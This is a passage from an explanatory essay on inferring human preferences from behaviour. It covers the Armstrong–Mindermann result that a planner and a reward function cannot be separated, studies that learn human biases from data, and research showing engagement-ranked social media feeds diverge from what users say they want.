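| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest value |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |
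| Impulsive | 10 now, −15 later | 0 | Gives extra weight to the present |

If the impulsive smoker has a β of 0.6, a cigarette is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 at the moment of choice, so they light it. A cigarette planned for next week is worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3, so they also intend to quit.

All four explanations predict the same smoking, but what would help the smoker depends on which one is true. A program designed to satisfy the smoker's preferences would buy more cigarettes for the rational smoker, take them away from the perverse one, help the impulsive one quit, and have no reason to do anything for the indifferent one. The perverse explanation sounds absurd because people rarely pursue what they most dislike, but we know that from background knowledge about people, not from the record of smoking.

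### Why any reward function fits

For any policy π, the proof defines a planner p that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so the pair (p, R) fits the policy. A planner that always chooses smoking is therefore consistent with a reward for smoking, a reward for abstaining, or a reward unrelated to smoking.

An observer who doesn't count this as planning can keep the planner rational and adjust the reward function instead. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, then every action is what the person wanted. Suppose the impulsive smoker signs a contract that fines them for smoking. The adjusted reward function includes a reward for signing, so it can explain the signature without a wish to quit, even though signing looks like evidence of one.

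Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is harmless: adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, changes neither the best action nor the order of preference. The second is that the same behaviour can be optimal under two reward functions in one environment but not in another, as with the gym visitors who went for fitness or for the pleasure of the visit. If a person always chooses optimally, observing them in enough different environments removes the second ambiguity.

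Knowing a person's every action does not reveal whether they are rational or perverse. A rational planner, which picks the action with the highest value under a reward function R, acts the same in every environment as a perverse planner, which picks the action with the lowest value under −R. If the price of cigarettes doubles, a rational smoker with reward R and a perverse smoker with reward −R will both quit or both carry on.

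### What a wrong guess could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a helper could do by acting on the wrong reward function. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy would. They borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for programs that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

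A short calculation shows where the half comes from. Let h be the helper's policy, and compare a reward function with its opposite:

regret of h under R + regret of h under −R = (highest possible earnings under R) − (lowest possible earnings under R)

The helper's rewards under R and −R cancel because one is the negative of the other. The right-hand side is the largest possible regret under R, so at least one of the two regrets on the left is at least half of that.

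Suppose the helper can only bring cigarettes or throw them away, and the right choice scores 1 and the wrong one −1. If it commits to either choice, it may score 2 less than the right choice would have. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss relative to the right choice is 1, whichever choice is right, and no policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

This worst-case bound does not show that a large error is likely. The machine-learning conference NIPS published its reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). One referee found little new in the bound and thought the argument about simplicity was the main contribution.

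### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. In the usual Bayesian version of the rule, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's initial probability.

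One might expect this to eliminate the contrived explanations. They survive for the following reasons:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. One more short instruction, "apply this planner to this reward function", turns it into a program for the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. A different short instruction turns the policy into the indifferent planner. Adding a reward function that is zero everywhere costs almost nothing.
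3. Another instruction turns the policy into the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does. A planner that picks the highest immediate reward completes the pair, and reversing both parts gives one more.
4. All three of these pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take at most 200, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,200 bits. Any sensible explanation and its opposite also have similar lengths, because a short instruction reverses both the planner and the reward function.

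The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Occam's razor would favour the correct pair, but only because the designer had already chosen it. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be for different choices of languages. The results therefore apply to languages in which the instructions above are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable languages meet this condition, since finding the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison, though what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

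A small difference in length can still matter. If reversing a pair takes ten extra bits, the original starts out about a thousand times more probable than its opposite. In a language with a short word for "minimise" and a longer one for "maximise", the opposite could start out more probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would favour a wrong answer. They give three arguments. First, a sensible explanation must include much detail about biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate or wine. Second, it must settle what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. When psychologists asked people about the Allais problem, respondents differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an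 argument. Third, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple way to derive wants from behaviour and have not found one.

These arguments are suggestive, but extra information does not always make a program longer. The instruction "print the squares of the numbers from 1 to a million" is far shorter than the list it prints, and it also shows how the list is generated. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might likewise work by representing their actual wants and biases. The failure of past searches is also weak evidence, since physicists took centuries to find short laws of motion. The referee in the NIPS reviews first called a version of this assumption unjustified, then found the explanation in the reply convincing.

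| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits some planner | Proved |
| Any helper can face half the worst possible regret | Proved |
| Degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, if the language makes the conversions short | Proved |
| Reversing a pair hardly changes its complexity, under the same condition | Proved |
| Reasonable programming languages meet that condition | Semi-formal argument |
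| The sensible explanation is well above the minimum complexity | Conjecture |

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent planner is not ruled out even if slow programs also count as complex. The other degenerate pairs are not ruled out either if planners can read the program that computes a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then build new degenerate pairs by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the made-to-measure reward function in the others.

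### Why physicists can ignore the problem

Physicists also face rival theories with identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity. But an engineer could use either theory to launch a satellite, so it makes no practical difference which is true.

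The choice of explanation matters when inferring preferences, because a helper acts on the reward function as well as the prediction. A commenter on the essay describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. On one explanation, drinking coffee is a mistake because the person would rather manage without it. On another, avoiding heroin is the mistake because the person would want more after trying it. Both explanations can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but a helper that accepted the second would supply heroin.

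The choice of explanation also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a misleading advert makes someone buy a product. The advert may have given them a new desire, which they act on rationally, or it may have overridden their judgement while their desires stayed the same. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts can fit the person's full policy. A program that treats the purchase as evidence of a new desire may calculate that it serves people best by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy.

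Nobody will ever have a person's full policy, but Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar problem with ordinary data. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A program that models them as enjoying boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. One that models the goal correctly could predict every day, but two mistakes about the plan would reduce its accuracy to 98%, and anyone choosing between the programs by accuracy would pick the wrong motive. Steinhardt and Evans accept that how the person works might reveal the goal, but they warn that models which ignore an underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted better than models that tried to include it.

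### What people assume about one another

People routinely infer what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that cannot be learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be.

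In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson discussed a similar problem in understanding a speaker of an unknown language. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and a listener knows neither. If a speaker says a certain sentence whenever it rains, the listener could take it to mean "it is raining", or could take it to mean "it is sunny" and conclude that the speaker is wrong every time. Davidson's principle of charity rules out the second reading, because it has the listener assume that speakers are mostly right and consistent.

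Davidson thought this assumption was unavoidable. If someone's beliefs seemed almost entirely false, we would have no grounds for saying they had beliefs at all. The same reasoning would rule out the perverse smoker, since "wanting" something would lose its meaning if people always avoided what they wanted. But we could not use it to choose between the rational smoker and the impulsive one, because both behave reasonably enough for us to interpret them.

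The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance makes a related assumption. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, and argued that they would still miss real patterns that can be seen only by treating people as agents. This is a good reply to the claim that perfect prediction makes talk of wants unnecessary. But the rational and perverse smokers produce the same pattern, and Dennett's observer favours the rational explanation because the intentional stance assumes rationality from the start.

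*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes Dennett's aim of predicting behaviour from the aim of satisfying someone's preferences. The essay argues that people satisfy preferences using an evolved capacity for empathy, which makes certain explanations feel natural. A program without this capacity could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and the essay adds that the program "would not be wrong".

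The commenter Veedrac objected that this confuses a scale with the thing it measures. The numbers on a thermometer are arbitrary, and a scale could run from hot to cold, but some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, a person really prefers a happy life to one of agony, whatever numbers an observer assigns. The theorem doesn't contradict this, since it concerns only what an observer can infer from behaviour. Someone with an unlabelled thermometer can find out which end is hot by holding it near a fire. An observer of people needs a comparable case in which the person's preference is already known.

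A comment on *reward learning summary* suggests a different assumption, based on evolution. The observer would score each planner by how well it usually does when given a random reward function, and would treat high-scoring planners as more likely to exist. The perverse planner would score terribly and the indifferent one would do no better than chance, but a perfectly rational planner would score best. Without some further assumption, the observer would therefore favour the explanation that the smoker has always wanted to smoke.

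### Speech, regret and brains

The smoker might say that they want to quit. This would be valuable new information to an observer who lacks the full policy, but in the thought experiment speech is part of the policy, so the observer already knew what the smoker would say. To infer a motive from the statement, the observer still has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their wants. That assumption is reasonable but sometimes false, since a smoker may only be telling a doctor what the doctor hopes to hear. Regret needs interpretation too, because someone can feel bad after a choice they would make again.

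How a person reaches a decision is a different kind of evidence from the decision itself, because two people with the same policy can reach their decisions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing confidently. Two motives with exactly opposite reward functions could explain her decision to stay in. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win.

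Looking at Alice's decision process could reveal her motive. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. But the observer must know which part of the process represents her chance of winning, and a brain has no labels to identify that part, as variable names may do in a computer program.

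In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete model of the human brain would help to infer motives. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Such a rule might need fewer assumptions than one for inferring them from behaviour. Researchers might find, for instance, that one pattern of brain activity accompanies most of the things people call wanting, though they would still rely on people's reports to label the pattern.

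### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much progress a program could make with a few broad assumptions and no list of biases. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. The same actions would also fit a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

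One approach assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a perverse planner, who always acts against their own goals, is also perfectly consistent. The approach therefore also assumes either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

The people were simulated agents moving around small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, and others had present bias, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a noisier version, which made twelve in all. A neural network replaced the planner. In the version with known rewards, the researchers trained the network to reproduce the agents' recorded behaviour from those rewards. They then fixed the network and searched for the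 rewards that would explain behaviour in the remaining grids. In the version that assumed near-rationality, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

The table shows averages over the twelve types of agent. The prediction column gives accuracy on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The last column gives the true reward that a perfect planner could earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the highest possible true reward.

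| Method | Actions predicted | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 59% | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 59% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 60% | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting near rationality | 61% | 86.4% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 69% | 2.6% |

The method that assumed nothing about rationality was the best at predicting the actions of every type of agent, even on new grids, but it was almost useless for working out what the agents wanted. An engineer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the worst one for helping anybody. The theorem allows for this problem, and the result shows that it can happen in practice. The result also shows that a fairly loose assumption about rationality can be enough to avoid it.

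Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successful methods because a neural network is an imprecise planner. For perfectly rational agents, learning the planner from known rewards earned 86.9% of the true reward, while an exact planning formula earned 98.1%. The exact formula earned more than 96% for agents with present bias, even though it did not model the bias. But it earned only 8.7% for noisy agents, so a learned planner is safer when nobody knows what errors to expect. They concluded that a mixture of learning and known biases would work best for the foreseeable future.

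Applying the method to real people would require tasks in which their wants are known. Chess is an obvious candidate, but someone who overlooks traps in chess may read phone contracts carefully. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) describes a more modest approach that estimates only the β in the Boltzmann formula, separately for each way of collecting evidence. Comparing two options may be much easier than demonstrating a task, for example, so people make fewer errors. Fitting β to data improved the inferred rewards in simulations and with real people, even when their errors were systematic. Overestimating people's rationality could make the inferences much worse.

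### People who are still learning

An observer could assume that people get better at choosing, rather than that they already choose well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses the example of a film service whose user is still discovering which films they like. The user finds out how much they enjoy each film, but the service has a record only of what they watch.

Suppose first that the user's average loss from not watching their favourite genre shrinks towards zero. The service can then do nearly as well as the user by assuming that the genre they watched last is their favourite. But no method can guarantee that the service will learn anything more. A user who watches only thrillers may find everything else boring or may enjoy every genre equally, and in either case they lose nothing by choosing a thriller.

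The service can learn more if the user keeps making Boltzmann errors as their own estimates of the rewards become accurate. The long-run share of each genre then shows how much they like it. If β is 1 and the user settles at 73% thrillers and 27% comedies, the difference in value is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. The researchers proved that the average error of estimates made this way shrinks over time if the user learns quickly enough. Guarantees for two other measures of error are still conjectures. The calculation also requires the right β. If β were 2, the same shares would imply a difference of only about 0.5.

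Errors are informative here for the same reason as in the simulations by Chan and colleagues. In another of their examples, two rewards lie beyond a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one is larger.

Both results rest on the assumption that people's choices come to reflect their wants, which rules out the perverse planner. That is plausible for films, but it implies that someone who has smoked for forty years has found out what they like best. An analyst who relied on it could allow for early mistakes but would count a lifelong one as a preference.

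### Language models with instructed preferences

Researchers can't assign preferences to human volunteers, but they can tell a language model what to care about. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 24 sets of priorities. For example, some instructions told the model to care only about its own earnings, and others only about the environment. The models then played three games with a scripted partner. In one they contributed to a shared fund, in another they contributed to prevent a possible loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could run out.

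The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight a model gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. They jointly estimated five ways in which its decisions could fall short of those preferences: discounting the future, looking only one round ahead, making Boltzmann errors, repeating its last action and occasionally choosing at random.

The estimated preferences broadly matched the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the game, but they were less reliable in detail. When the instructions gave material outcomes a weight of one third or one half, the average estimates were 0.47 and 0.48 respectively. The joint model predicted new choices better than a version that fixed the preferences at their instructed values and re-estimated only the errors. When the researchers applied a fitted model to a different game, it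 usually predicted the chosen action at least as well as assuming that the language model followed its instructions perfectly.

These results support using the estimates for prediction. They are weaker evidence about the language models' preferences, and Abels and colleagues state that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making. Their formula makes some separation possible by assuming that a higher value never makes an option less likely to be chosen. This assumption rules out the perverse planner regardless of the data. The formula also allows only the five listed errors, so any other error may be counted as a preference.

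Researchers can't be sure of a model's motives from its instructions either, because a language model may not adopt the priorities in its prompt. Models told to care only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, but only 0.42 in the game with the shared resource. The instruction may have had less influence in the second game, or the models may have misjudged how their choices would affect the resource. Researchers could ask the models to calculate what would remain after each possible choice. A wrong calculation would suggest a planning error, but a correct one would not show that the models had used it when they chose.

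## Social media feeds: predicting clicks and missing what users want

Social media companies are in a similar position to the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. They predict what each user will do next from long records of what that user has clicked on, watched and replied to. The records don't show whether the user was glad to have seen a post, so working out what people want from a feed is an inversion problem. Unlike the observer in the proof, a company can ask its users. Researchers who have done so found that people's answers differ from what their clicks suggest.

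### How a feed ranks posts

A social media feed can show each user only a small fraction of what is posted. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that the 42 million daily users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred. The company's programs remove illegal material, pick candidate posts for each user, rank them and insert advertisements.

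The order depends mainly on predicted engagement, meaning the actions a user is likely to take on seeing a post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In simplified form, each post gets a score:

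score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The company that runs a feed chooses how much weight to give each predicted action. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. They have a 2% chance of liking an annoying political post and a 1% chance of replying to it. If the feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27, the photo scores 0.127 and the political post scores 0.29, so the political post appears first. This ranking relies on revealed preference, because it treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see more of the same.

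### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when a company whose only goal is to make its users happy relies on this assumption. Like the pantry that kept ordering Doritos, the company may keep giving users more of something they want taken away, as a host might by refilling a guest's bowl of potato chips.

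Their model divides a user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and can tell when it has seen enough. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
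- W is the value of what the user could have done with the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the researchers call moreishness.

The first phase of a visit lasts until the reflective self wants to stop. In this phase, the user always sees one item, sees a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each brings an average gain of v − W.

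In the second phase, the reflective self wants to leave but can only do so when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The user sees one extra item with probability p, another with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). These extra items have no value for the reflective self, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

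expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can estimate this utility in advance, and the user stays away if it is negative. The table shows four cases with W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Fairly moreish | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 items | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 5/7 | 0.8 | 7.5 items | 0 |
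| Interesting for longer | 0 | 13/15 | 7.5 items | 3.75 |

Making the content very moreish lengthens the average session from 5 items to 7.5, but the user then gains nothing from the visit. Making it interesting for longer lengthens the session by the same amount and increases the user's gain by half. A company that measures only session length would record the same improvement in both cases.

If p rises above 5/7, a visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting, and they quit. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the company can change only moreishness, and that the content with the highest engagement then leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

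Engagement can also be a misleading measure of utility when no impulse is involved. A cookery channel could replace short, useful videos with long ones that are slower to reach the point. If q rises to 0.9 and v falls to 1.2, with p still at zero, the average session doubles to 10 items while utility falls from 2.5 to 2.

Moreish content can also be good for people, since what appeals to the impulsive self may be more enjoyable for the reflective self too. Suppose v equals 1.5 + 0.8p, so each item's value rises with its moreishness. Utility then climbs from 2.5 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.86. Up to p = 0.5, a company that pursued engagement would also make its users better off.

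Other data could help a company tell these cases apart. If users say they wanted to see 5 items and the records show 7.5, the 2.5 unwanted items imply that p is 5/7. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are also a warning sign, because people with better things to do give up on moreish content first. The company could also insert a suggested break into the feed. If many users leave there, their reflective selves had probably wanted to leave already.

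### What Twitter users said about their tweets

The model shows only that engagement and satisfaction can differ. Milli and colleagues tested whether they actually do in a study of Twitter in February 2023, having registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed ranked by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second set served as a baseline because users had deliberately chosen to follow those accounts. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

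Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the newest-first list by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first list. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, participants felt somewhat worse about the other political side and slightly better about their own.

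Overall, participants said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the newest-first list, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their feed, so time spent supports ranking more strongly than people's answers do.

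The researchers also tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter's ranking produced.

However, the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side as before. An earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards people of the reader's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may differ because people endorse it on reflection as well as on impulse.

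A small change appeared to avoid this drawback. The researchers broke ties between tweets with the same score by whether they expressed hostility, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Both versions could only reorder about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a feed drawing on millions of posts might behave differently. The researchers also could not find out how long people would have stayed on a site that used either version.

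### Values and replies on X

Epstein and colleagues asked more broadly whether X promotes posts that express what its users care about in life. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, who reported how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

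The researchers used a rank correlation to compare people's own values with those in posts from the accounts they had chosen and with those the algorithm promoted. This correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The posts tended to match people's values, with an average correlation of 0.30. From those posts, the algorithm tended to promote values that mattered less to them, with an average correlation of −0.15. It favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules over posts about caring and dependability.

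The researchers suspected that replies were responsible. Their browser extension had recorded what participants did over the next 24 hours, and the table shows how closely the values in those posts matched the participants' own.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |

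People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they often seem to have replied to argue. Because replies count so heavily in the score, arguing with a post can bring a user more posts like it, which lead to more arguments. Democrats may be more exposed to this cycle if they encounter more posts that express values they reject. A replication also found a large difference between the parties, although the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive in that study.

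The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The records of personal engagement cover 149 people and 961 actions, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the cause directly. According to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the study found that people engage more with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts, which make up most of the engagement, suggest the opposite.

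A person's values are also an imperfect guide to what they want to read. Someone who values kindness most may still want to know about a proposed prison law. Users in the Twitter study answered a more direct question, whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown, and the result was milder. They were lukewarm about the algorithm's choices overall and disliked mainly the political ones.

### Habit, self-control and enjoyment

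Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much time people spend on social media against their own wishes, which neither of the studies above measured. About 2,000 American adults took part in their experiment and installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had weakened the habit, since people who used them only for the enjoyment of the moment should have returned to their old level.

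Habits aren't necessarily harmful, so a second treatment tested for self-control problems by offering another random group a form of commitment: daily time limits they could set on each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override them. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted them and kept them until the final weeks. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

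The gym experiments showed that people sometimes choose commitments by mistake. Allcott and colleagues argue that such mistakes are less likely with limits on phone use, because their participants set and kept limits repeatedly over 12 weeks, while the gym members made one decision about an unfamiliar contract. The people who used the limits most tended to report more trouble controlling their phone use.

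Using social media less also weakens the habit over time, so the 22 minutes understates the long-run effect. Using a structural model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how far the limits solve self-control problems. Participants were volunteers, the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits.

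People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Feed designers would therefore be wrong to assume that everyone scrolls out of weakness or that everyone scrolls for enjoyment, and the second assumption would be badly wrong for the 13%.

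The researchers put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of users' total benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People can therefore use an app more than they would like and still be much better off than without it. The payments improved an overall index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

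### The case for trusting behaviour

Survey answers can mislead too. People may tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear, or describe the person they would like to be. Someone may ask for documentaries and then watch and enjoy a comedy every evening. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) mentions that Netflix once held a competition to predict viewers' ratings of DVDs but later found viewing behaviour more useful for its business. What helps a business may not help its viewers, but it is hard to argue that a rating shows what people really prefer if it predicts neither what they watch nor whether they come back.

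Impulsive enjoyment may also deserve some weight. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the reflective self's preferences count, which is as open to dispute as putting a gym member's plan ahead of the decision on the day. In their model, very moreish content leads the user to see 2.5 extra items, each of which lowers utility by 1. If the impulsive self's pleasure in each extra item added 1, it would offset that loss, and utility would stay at 2.5.

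Allcott and colleagues propose a test based on how much time users want to allow themselves in future. A feature is addictive in their sense if it increases use but makes people want to restrict their future time. Other features also increase use, but make people want to allow themselves more time. The test still gives priority to people's plans over their choices in the moment, although each person makes their own plan.

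Even a person with perfect self-control may use an app they wish did not exist. If all of a student's friends arrange their evenings on it, leaving means missing out. Allcott and colleagues cite research in which users appeared to benefit from social media when judged in isolation, but the overall benefit turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stayed off it. An observer can infer from the student's choice to stay that the student really prefers to use the app while everyone else does, but not whether the student would prefer that nobody used it.

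A company may also want engagement whether or not users are glad of it, because most platforms earn their money from advertising and longer sessions bring in more revenue. A company that knew exactly how hard its content was to put down might still make it harder, provided that few people quit. Better measurement of what users want will not help much if a company has no reason to act on it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial.

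### Surveys, reranking and controls

Companies already ask users about posts, for example "How interested are you in this post?" Few people answer, so companies train programs to predict what the others would have said. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts with experience of seven major platforms agreed that using these predictions in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. That gives companies a commercial reason to use surveys. But clicks are far more plentiful than survey answers and easier to predict, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

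Researchers can also reorder posts without asking the company. In one experiment on Twitter, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that were hostile to political opponents further down people's feeds. Users liked and shared posts as much as before, which suggests that a feed can be made less hostile without reducing engagement, at least in the short run.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let people choose which values their feeds should promote. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values, and a program reordered the feed by combining these ratings with the weight the user gave each value. Across 188 feeds, a pair of posts appeared in the same order in the original and new versions about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

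In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell their reordered feed from the original when neither was labelled. They found this harder when they had adjusted several values at once, though the difficulty levelled off. This shows that people's settings had a visible effect, but not that people were happier with the feed or would keep using it. Epstein, who worked on both studies of values, told Stanford HAI that feeds ranked this way could merely echo people's tastes.

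Simple controls have had mixed results. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted, even with buttons such as "show less". The time limits in the phone experiment worked better, partly because the researchers helped people set them. Most phones offer limits, but few people use them, and users can usually override them at once. Allcott and colleagues are studying versions that make people wait a few minutes before extending a limit. If the temptation fades quickly, a short wait may be enough for people to make the choice they would have made in advance, and they can still continue if they have a good reason.

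Turning off a feed's algorithm may not undo its effects. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises a study of nearly 5,000 X users in which switching on the "For You" feed moved people towards more conservative political views. The shift persisted after they went back to a newest-first feed, possibly because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Researchers who studied Facebook and Instagram for up to three months found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups, so lasting effects may depend on the platform or the attitude.

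### Learning weaknesses before wants

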